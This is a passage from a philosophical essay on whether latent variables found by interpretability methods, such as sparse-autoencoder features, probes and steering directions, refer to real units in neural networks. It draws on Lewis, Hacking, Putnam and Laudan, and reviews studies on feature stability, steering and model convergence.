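However, two things can come equally close to fitting a term. Newton held that a body's mass is the same for every observer and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity. Butterfield and Gomes accept that sometimes no candidate is clearly the closest.

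When several lists of things fit a theory, the Carnap sentence implies that the theory's terms name the things on one of the lists, but nothing determines which. Lewis objected that this would make the choice arbitrary and concluded that the terms name nothing. He also counted such a theory as false, because he thought scientists who propose a theory implicitly claim that only one list fits.

He thought that scientists could reasonably hope that only one set of things would fit a good theory. The theory might have fitted something else if the world had been different, but it needs only one fit in the actual world. The old vocabulary also includes words that aren't limited to what people can see, such as "bigger than", which keep their ordinary meanings when scientists apply them to hidden things. Keeping those meanings fixed weakens Newman's objection but doesn't fully answer it, as with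 "attached to" in the theory about grains of sand.

Lewis proposed to test his disagreement with Carnap by seeing what people would say if they came to believe that a theory had several fits. If they called the theory false, Lewis would be right, and if they called it true, Carnap would be. If they couldn't decide, the two accounts would be rival proposals about how to use the words. This third outcome seems quite likely. If a second trio had also done everything in the detective's story, the guests might not know whether to call the story false or incomplete.

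Lewis's rule is too strict in one way. Suppose every list that fits a theory has electrons in first place, but the lists differ in second place. On his rule, neither term names anything, so one badly specified term stops all the others from referring. A better rule would be that a term refers if every list has the same thing in its place. "Electron" would then refer even if the second term did not.

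One of Lewis's examples, a machine that a theory describes by its states, resembles a neural network. The theory has laws such as "in state 1, this input causes state 2 and that output". Lewis expected that once engineers had fully worked out the internal structure of an ordinary machine, they would find only one set of internal states that obey the laws. For a neural network, whether only one set fits depends on what counts as a state. If any function of the activations counts, however complicated, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the network will have states to fit every algorithm for its task.

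Lewis's method can handle B₁ with a suitable restriction. A researcher can define a term for "the state that a matching first pair puts the network into", which picks out the same state whether the researcher labels it "same" or "not different". The term then refers to something in the network, but the definition doesn't settle what that state represents.

### Rotating the factors

Factor analysis has an exact version of the problem of several fits. It explains people's scores on many tests by a few unobserved factors, as Spearman explained them by one. Each test has a loading on each factor, which is the factor's weight in the score. In this example there are three tests and two uncorrelated factors, f₁ and f₂, each with a variance of 1. The last two columns give the loadings after a rotation of 45 degrees, which replaces the factors with h₁ and h₂:

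| Test | f₁ | f₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Following written directions on a map | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

To get the covariance of two tests, multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For vocabulary and map directions, the original factors give 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, and the rotated ones give 0.71 × 1.41 − 0.71 × 0 = 1. For vocabulary and jigsaws, both give 0. The same holds for any angle. If Λ is the table of loadings and R is the matrix for the rotation, then

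(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing.

The new factors are easy to interpret. If f₁ is verbal ability and f₂ is spatial ability, then

h₁ = 0.71 (f₁ + f₂)

h₂ = 0.71 (f₂ − f₁)

h₁ is overall ability, and h₂ is how far a person's spatial ability exceeds their verbal ability. Everyone who has the first two quantities also has the other two. A theory consisting only of the claim that two uncorrelated factors produce these covariances therefore fits both pairs and infinitely many others, so under Lewis's rule its terms refer to nothing.

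Statisticians usually choose a rotation that makes many loadings zero or nearly zero. This favours f₁ and f₂, which have two zeros in the table, over h₁ and h₂, which have one. The extra zero makes the result easier to read but doesn't make it true. Choosing this way would give the right pair if people had separate verbal and spatial abilities and most tests used only a few abilities. It would give the wrong pair if one process raised or lowered all of a person's scores and another shifted the balance between words and shapes.

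Further assumptions can sometimes settle the choice. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then h₁ can be −1.41, 0 or 1.41, and whenever it is not 0, h₂ must be 0. The rotated factors are uncorrelated but not independent, so someone who knew that the true factors were independent could reject the rotated ones. If f₁ and f₂ were normally distributed, knowing this wouldn't help, because the rotated factors would be independent too.

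Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and assumptions together allow only one value for it. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover latents from unlabelled data without additional structure. They mention one kind of autoencoder that uses pairs of texts that differ in certain concepts. It can provably recover those concepts, apart from their order and scale, but it will not separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

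### When sparsity picks the right directions

An SAE also needs an assumption of this kind, and uses sparsity. Its penalty applies to the latents' values on each text, whereas the statistician counts zeros among the loadings, but the effect is similar. Suppose a network stores two features in perpendicular directions, and only one is active in most texts. An SAE with the right directions needs one latent at 1 for such a text. With both directions turned by 45 degrees, it would need two latents at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. It would also need an extra latent for the negative direction, since latents can't be negative. The penalty is therefore lower for the right directions. When features usually occur together, as in the example of coloured shapes, it can be lower for a mixture.

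*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem about when a sparse description is unique. The theorem assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a larger set, that the directions are distinct enough for the amount of each to be recovered, and that the inputs include many varied examples of every combination of K directions. Under these assumptions, no other suitable set of directions can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer active at a time. A smaller set can describe them exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many directions at a time.

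In their informal example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need another word to subtract the sidewalk. Using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" takes no more vocabulary and makes descriptions shorter.

The example also shows how much depends on the variety of the inputs. For somebody who never saw a tree without a sidewalk, "sidewalktree" would work well. Peng and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that such features are unique if a language model is built from them, not that it is built from them.

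### Different seeds, different features

A random seed determines the starting values of an SAE's weights. If the training data and the penalty determined a single set of features, the seed should make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with different seeds on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had about 33,000 latents.

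One study used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. It matched them once by their encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once by their decoder directions, which rebuild the activations. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE, with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

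Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good guide to when it would be active. Its partner in the other SAE responded to letters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

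They also found that instability depended on the method. An older kind of SAE, which penalizes the sum of the latents, was more stable than the newer TopK kind, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. They attribute the differences to the many solutions that training can settle on. If some of these are worse than others, failing to find the same features isn't yet evidence that several sets fit equally well.

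A theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. Two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will learn the same features, given enough data, if four conditions hold: they have the same objective, the samples represent it accurately, training gets close to the best solution, and all the best solutions have the same features. The theorem assumes the last condition, called identifiability, without proving it.

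In experiments on the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the features of an SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29 per cent. Training on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as training with more data. Too little data therefore accounts for some of the mismatch, but the experiments can't establish that more data would remove the rest.

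### The plane and its axes

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Across 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds, features reappeared about 75 per cent of the time on average, though most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the model was different and a match required only similar decoder directions.

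The features that almost never reappeared were usually less important. They were active less often, and removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. Their automatic descriptions were much more likely to mention fragments of words.

These features varied from run to run, but together they filled much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues think that the SAEs often find the same region but divide it up differently, as in the rotation problem, where the plane stays fixed while its axes turn. In tests on artificial data, SAEs also recovered the region that contained the true features, but not the features themselves. By the researchers' measure, the region in GPT-2 took up about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so the evidence from that model is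 less precise than the comparison with a fixed plane suggests.

On the amended version of Lewis's rule, a name for a stable feature could refer even though other latents change with the seed. Names for the unstable latents would refer to nothing in particular, but a name for the region they share could still refer. Lewis's original rule would allow almost none of this, because a single unstable latent would make every name in the SAE fail to refer.

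Researchers can also train an SAE to have stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from 96 SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But selecting features for stability doesn't ensure that they are correct. All the SAEs in the pool had a similar bias toward sparsity, so if that bias favours "red circle" over "red" and "circle", they could all contain the same error.

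### Splitting as dictionaries grow

The latents an SAE learns depend on how many it has, as well as on the seed. A small SAE may have one latent for a broad property where a larger SAE has several narrower ones. If latents kept splitting indefinitely as SAEs grew, there would be no right size at which to call the latents the model's features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a complete list of basic features. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others could only replace latents that the smaller SAE already had. They also trained an SAE on the latent directions of another SAE, and found that latents in a large SAE often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

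The inserted latents are good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The second experiment is harder to interpret, because being a combination of other things doesn't make something less basic. Overall ability is a sum of verbal and spatial ability, but verbal ability is equally a combination of the rotated factors, since f₁ = 0.71h₁ − 0.71h₂. We need a further reason to prefer the components before concluding that they are the real units.

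Peng and colleagues reach a different conclusion about size. If their assumptions hold, small SAEs should find the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent.

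They also found that a broad latent, for words beginning with "a", became harder to find as the SAEs grew and then reappeared in the largest ones. The latent no longer became harder to find when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at a time as the largest, which suggests that some splitting comes from allowing too few active latents rather than from the model.

These results are good evidence against the view that features always split further. But a "match" means a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of just over 45 degrees. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would match both. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never come this close, so the matches aren't accidents, but some could pair a feature with a mixture that contains it.

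Even on Peng and colleagues' theory, some directions are not unique. Suppose that one feature, such as food, is active whenever another, such as potatoes, is. Let z₁ and z₂ be their values, and a₁ and a₂ their directions. Then for any λ that isn't negative,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side gives the same activations with a different direction for potatoes. Both latents are active on exactly the same texts as before, and no more latents are needed. So a researcher can know when the potato feature is active even if nothing about the activations determines which direction is "the potato direction".

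### Two features called coffee

Labels add a further choice, because two latents can have nearly the same description. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on SAE features, using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they increased its value, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

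A latent in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to complete a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent was supposed to track exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. The researchers chose these examples rather than sampling at random, so the study can't establish how common such mistakes are.

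The latent in layer 29 is real and affects what the model writes, and its label is right much of the time. By Lewis's standard of a near fit, a researcher who had studied only that layer could use "the coffee feature" to refer to it, while being badly wrong about what it was. If the researcher switched off the feature to stop the model from discussing coffee, this would also change how the model wrote about funerals. Allowing near fits lets scientists keep referring to a thing while they correct their mistakes about it, but it also means that a term can refer to something even when its label isn't safe to rely on.

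### When two models must share a latent

If sparsity can't always settle which latents are right, agreement between models might. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's latent must be recoverable from another's, even though the two models may work quite differently. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and explain the connection between them with different latents. Their theorem uses two conditions:

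- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the first condition, then Alice's must be a function of Bob's.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same bicycle, which is either red or blue. Each was taken in a street or a park, independently of the other and of the colour. Alice's latent is the colour. It meets the first condition because the photographs have nothing else in common, and the second because either photograph reveals it. Bob may use any other latent that makes the photographs independent. If his latent left the colour uncertain, there would be some chance of a red bicycle in one photograph and a blue one in the other. That never happens, so his latent must determine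 the colour.

Without redundancy, the guarantee fails. Alice might use the colour together with the setting of the first photograph, and Bob the colour together with the setting of the second. Each latent makes the photographs independent, but neither agent can work out the other's latent from their own. More generally, Bob could always use either observation, X₁ or X₂, as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever latent he chooses, each observation alone must determine it.

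Ability in the two-question exam is not a natural latent, because you can't tell from a single answer whether a student is strong or weak. This is why a model with only one kind of student could make the same predictions. In an exam with 1,000 such questions, a strong student gets about 400 right in each half and a weak one about 200, so you can identify the student's group from either half almost without error. Any model that makes the same predictions, and has a latent that makes the two halves independent, must also distinguish strong students from weak ones. The theorem allows for such small errors, but natural latents don't always exist, even approximately.

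The theorem improves on comparing SAEs by their directions, because it gives a reason why models of very different kinds should agree. But it doesn't solve the rotation problem, because any reversible recoding of a natural latent is also a natural latent. If verbal and spatial ability together form one, so do overall ability and the difference between verbal and spatial ability. Two models can therefore be guaranteed to contain the same information and still divide it into different variables.

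The theorem also does not connect the latent to the world. Alice and Bob might agree that the students fall into two groups, when the real difference is that half of them had stolen the answers. Both models would contain the right distinction, but calling it "ability" would be a mistake. Alice and Bob could also share an error about what they observe. If both learned about bicycles from photographs taken through an orange filter, they could agree on a colour that none of the bicycles had.

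## Intervention, success and agreement between models as evidence

Scientists often take agreement between independent methods as evidence that a thing exists, although two models can agree and still share an error. They also cite what they can do with the thing and the success of the theory that posits it. Philosophers have based an argument for realism on each kind of evidence, and researchers now apply all three to neural networks.

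### Using a thing to produce effects

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking explained what made him believe in electrons. A friend was looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge, using a tiny ball of niobium, and had to change the charge on the ball. Hacking asked how, and the friend said that they sprayed it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". His argument runs roughly as follows:

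1. Physicists regularly build devices that use the causal properties of electrons to produce effects in something else.
2. They could not do this reliably if nothing had those properties.
3. So electrons exist.

The argument doesn't require a complete theory of electrons, because two physicists can build an electron gun together even if they disagree about what electrons ultimately are.

This test is easier to apply to a network than to almost anything in nature, since researchers can set any activation to any value. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues did so with a network trained on lists of Othello moves. They trained a probe to read the colour of each disc from the activations, then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The edited network made about 0.1 errors per position when predicting which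 moves were legal on that board, compared with about 2.7 for the unedited network. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the result can't be explained by the edit making the network behave as if it had received a different list of moves.

Li and colleagues' probe was a small neural network, because linear probes had done badly. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if they were trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. They could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations. Li and colleagues had found something the network used, but had described it in the wrong terms.

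In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAEs were trained only on text. When researchers held the latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. For a day, the public could talk to a version that brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything.

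The Othello edits are better evidence than Anthropic's edit, because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal when a disc changes colour, and the network's predictions matched those moves. Anthropic's edit tested a much looser prediction, that the model would talk about a bridge, and it required setting the latent to a value it never reaches on its own.

Even a reliable effect does not establish what produces it. In the 1780s the chemist Joseph Priestley heated a lead oxide in "inflammable air", which he took to be phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were thought to give off. He got lead, as he expected. The gas he used was real, and we call it hydrogen, but burning bodies do not generally give it off.

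### Why a push can work without a unit

A more serious objection is that pushing activations along a direction, which researchers call steering, can change behaviour even if the network has no unit there. Suppose that the later layers decide whether to reply in Arabic by computing a score *u·x* from the activations *x*. If a researcher adds α times some direction *d*, the score changes by

α (u·d)

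Pushing along any direction at less than a right angle to *u* therefore raises the score. If *d* and *u* both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, pushing along *d* has half the effect of pushing along *u*, and the researcher can make up the difference by pushing twice as hard. This may partly explain why SAEs that stayed close to their random starting values were as good as fully trained ones for editing a model's output.

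In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass both probing and steering tests even if the network doesn't use it. In a simplified case with two activations, the first is 1 on Arabic text and 0 on other text, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but a positive value would make the later layers produce Arabic. A direction that combines the two would pass both tests, although the network's output language normally depends on other activations.

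Arabic texts have a component of 0.71 along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) and other texts have none, so the direction works perfectly as a probe for Arabic. Giving an English text the same component changes its activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The second activation is now positive, and the model replies in Arabic, even though it never uses this direction on ordinary texts.

Ablation, which means removing a component to see what the network does without it, can expose the mistake. Removing the diagonal component from an Arabic text's activations changes them from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The second activation is still not positive, so the model behaves as before.

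In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe a case that passes this test. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues studied a network that generated pictures of scenes such as churches. They identified units that were active where the pictures contained trees, although nobody had trained the network to produce trees in particular. As they set more of these units to zero, trees disappeared from the pictures. But ablating a unit in this way can fail to reveal its role if another part of the network compensates for the loss.

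If readable latents were generally the network's own units, SAEs with more readable latents should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored readability by how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted when those latents would be active. They scored steering by having a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent.

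The rankings of SAEs by readability and by steering agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. In a random pair of SAEs, the more readable one would also be better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions, steering scores rose by about half, but their correlation with readability fell to roughly zero.

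These scores compare whole SAEs, so they don't establish that a readable latent steers no better than an unreadable one in the same SAE. A latent might also control its concept well but score low because the resulting text was clumsy. There is still reason to expect a gap between readability and steering, because other researchers have found that the latents that respond to a concept in the input are often different from those that make the model express it. A term such as "the coffee feature" might then refer to either kind of latent.

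Steering can also disturb concepts that the researcher didn't mean to change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter. Most SAE latents tracked only one of these. But when the researchers raised the best latent for a concept to five times its maximum, other concepts changed too.

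Each latent's score was the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the unrelated ones. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 for all but one of the SAEs. Each total covered seven to nine possibilities, such as "past tense" or "negative sentiment", so a score of 0.25 means that a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect. The best latents scored much higher.

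Side effects don't prove that a latent fails to match a unit. A language model may have learned that news is more often negative than science writing, in which case making a text more like news should also make it more negative. Similarly, flipping an Othello disc changes whether several moves are legal. A side effect counts against the match only if it differs from what the researcher's hypothesis implies, so the hypothesis needs to be specific enough to imply which effects should occur.

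Intervention therefore mainly tests whether a latent variable refers to something in the network. Steering and ablation together are better evidence of this than either alone. Intervention can also test whether the variable refers to something in the world, but only in cases like Othello, where independent facts about the board determine what the edit should do.

### Success without miracles

Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the argument in roughly this form:

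1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new phenomena.
2. If the theories were very far from the truth, this would be a miracle.
3. We should prefer a straightforward explanation of their success to a miraculous one.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit exist.

The no-miracles argument for scientific theories can also be made about a trained network, or about a researcher's explanation of one. Networks make accurate predictions about data they haven't encountered, which would be miraculous if their representations did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, it would be a strange coincidence for it to be badly wrong about how the network works.

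The second argument also requires that the activations represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, and the network must do worse at its task without that information. Researchers must also be able to make the network misrepresent the property, by copying in activations that carry the information so that the network treats an input as having the property when it does not.

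Their example of a successful explanation concerns a small network that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It had learned to add numbers on a scale that goes back to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock go back to 1 after 12. The explanation is that the network turns each number into angles and combines them using rules such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that other explanations do less well, and that a network's performance can drop when researchers replace part of the network with the explanation.

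The best-known objection to the original argument comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1981 listed theories that had been successful in their day even though their central terms, as far as we now know, referred to nothing. His examples included the phlogiston theory, the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and the theory that light travels through a medium called the ether.

The ether is the hardest of these to dismiss. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel presented a wave theory of light to the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, pointed out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. A false theory is supposed to need a miracle to achieve this kind of novel success.

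Realists usually reply that Fresnel's prediction didn't depend on the ether. It needed only the claim that light waves can reinforce and cancel one another, which physicists still accept. This is a good reply, but it weakens the argument's conclusion, because a theory's success then supports only the parts that the prediction required. For a network, someone has to find out which parts its predictions required, and good predictions alone don't show this. The network trained on orbits, for example, predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but had no usable version of gravitational force.

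Success is also weaker evidence if true theories are rare. Suppose that 1 theory in 100 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of false ones do. Out of 10,000 theories, 100 true ones and 495 false ones will succeed, so about 17 per cent of the successful theories will be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of the argument that allows for this. But any version must assume that false theories seldom succeed, and a critic would dispute that assumption for networks.

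Van Fraassen gave a further reason for doubt when he argued that the success of our theories is unsurprising, since scientists abandon the ones that fail. His point applies even better to networks, because training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. But selection explains success only on data like the data used for selection. If a network also succeeds under very different conditions, that success still needs explaining, and the no-miracles argument is strongest in such cases.

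The second use of the argument has the same weakness, since researchers also choose their explanations by how well they fit. Alignment maps can make an algorithm fit a network with random weights, so even a perfect fit may be due to the map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network has a single ideal explanation. That doesn't follow from their premises, because two explanations might predict the activations equally well, just as two rotations of the same factors predict the same test scores.

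### Stand-ins for concepts that people may lack

A network might have a variable that tracks something real for which people have no term. This is the reverse of the successful theories Laudan listed, which had terms for things that did not exist. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that this could leave scientists with successful predictions that they can't understand. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on accidental clues in the data. An "actually smart Hans" would rely on clues that generalise but that nobody recognises.

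Boge hesitates to say that networks have concepts. He proposes that they have stand-ins, which play the same causal role as concepts in a certain set of tasks but not in every task outside it. The tree units would be an example. They do what a concept of a tree would do when the network draws a church, but they might have none of the connections to wood, leaves and seasons that a person's concept has.

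There is some evidence that networks use patterns that people miss. Boge and de Regt describe a 2019 experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues prepared images whose only useful clues to the right label were patterns that a little noise would destroy. A network trained on these images still did well on ordinary ones, so the patterns were real regularities in pictures.

Boge and de Regt's main examples come from particle physics, where physicists identify short-lived particles by their invariant mass. In units where the speed of light is 1,

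m² = E² − p²

where E is the total energy of the particles that the original particle decays into, and p is the size of their total momentum. For example, if two photons with an energy of 62.5 GeV each fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the mass is 125 GeV, which is that of the Higgs boson.

Networks trained to pick out interesting collisions from energies and momenta did no better when researchers also gave them quantities such as invariant mass. In 2018 Spencer Chang and colleagues tested whether a network had learned to compute the mass from its inputs. They reweighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common, which removed the information in the mass while changing some other quantities only slightly. The network had been very accurate, but it then performed badly.

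This is good evidence that the network relied on information about mass, but not that any one of its variables stands for mass. Boge and de Regt point out that the test also depended on knowing what to look for. Physicists without the concept of invariant mass would hardly have noticed that anything was missing from the data.

Boge's definition concerns what a component does and leaves open what it refers to. A component that functions as a concept of trees in every church scene might track greenery rather than trees, just as a probe for truth might track obedience.

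Other philosophers have asked whether a network as a whole represents what it predicts. In 2022 Boge argued that its internal structure lacks the meaning that a scientific model needs. Emily Sullivan replied that highly idealised toy models represent their targets without resembling them closely, and that networks can do the same. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists who use a toy model assign its parts to parts of the target and reason about the target by examining the model. When they use a general-purpose network, they normally just read off a prediction. Kieval thinks probes and interventions don't change this, because they are mainly ways of explaining the network.

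He thinks that a network's design can partly make up for this. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed so that its estimates of the distances between amino acids tend to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two put together. Such a constraint gives scientists some reason to expect that the network tracks real structure, even if they can't interpret its parts.

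Kieval asks when scientists are entitled to use a network to reason about the world. This is different from asking whether its variables stand for anything, since a variable in AlphaFold2 could stand for a distance even if nobody had good reason to trust it. And if the network's distances obey a rule that its designers built in, that does not show that the network learned the rule.

A theory's success supports the claim that it gets something right, but is a poor guide to which of its terms refer. This holds both when we treat the network as the theory and ask whether its latent variables refer to anything in the world, and when we treat a researcher's explanation of the network as the theory and ask whether its terms refer to anything in the network.

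### Agreement between models

In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. They drew on phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the jiggling of tiny grains in water, yet they gave similar answers. Results like these persuaded most of the remaining sceptics that molecules exist. The argument is that if the methods agree, and are independent enough not to share the same errors, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing.

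Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar case for networks in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text, on this hypothesis, are different shadows of the same world.

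Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the proportion of the ten pictures whose captions are on the second list, so three matches give 0.3. Better language models agreed more with the image models.

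Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, both models may pair one car with another because there is nothing closer. With millions, the image model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. In their version of the test, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

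That is still thousands of times the chance level, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same treatment. Agreement between image and language models stayed steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1 per cent. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

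Part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 60 each have 3,600, so the best match may score higher in bigger networks by chance.

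Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the picture-caption pairs, repeating the calculation, and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Convergence in the overall layout largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues note that these neighbourhoods also covered about the nearest 1 per cent of items, so the remaining agreement is coarse too.

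Models may also agree because they have similar architectures, which can lead them to process the same inputs in similar ways whatever they have learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Networks with random weights agreed more (0.864, where 1 is perfect agreement) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models also agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right, except in mathematics.

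It would be hard to explain these results as convergence on the truth. But Usama and Chang used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated when there are many activations and few examples. The models' almost perfect agreement, 0.912, on a group of only five problems is one warning sign. The high score for untrained networks may therefore be partly due to the measure.

Evidence from intervention avoids some of these difficulties. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 45 models by the directions that make each word more likely. Let *u* be the direction that the model uses at its last layer to score a word, and let the matrix *J* record how, on average, small changes at an earlier layer affect the last one. Then

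v = Jᵀu

is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the word's score. Murphy and Brostow found that different models arrange these directions at similar angles to one another. A single rotation, fitted on some words, approximately carries the directions for other words from one model to another.

Researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into the activation space of a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added the result to the activations for a photograph of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. The method also worked with image classifiers trained on labelled pictures and no text, so the picture model's joint training on images and text may not fully explain the match.

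This is the best evidence so far that agreement between models isn't just an effect of architecture or measurement. It is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' results, because telling dogs from elephants requires only broad categories. But it doesn't establish that each model has a unit for "elephant", because Murphy and Brostow defined each direction by its effect on the output. Such a direction could steer the model even if the model didn't normally use it.

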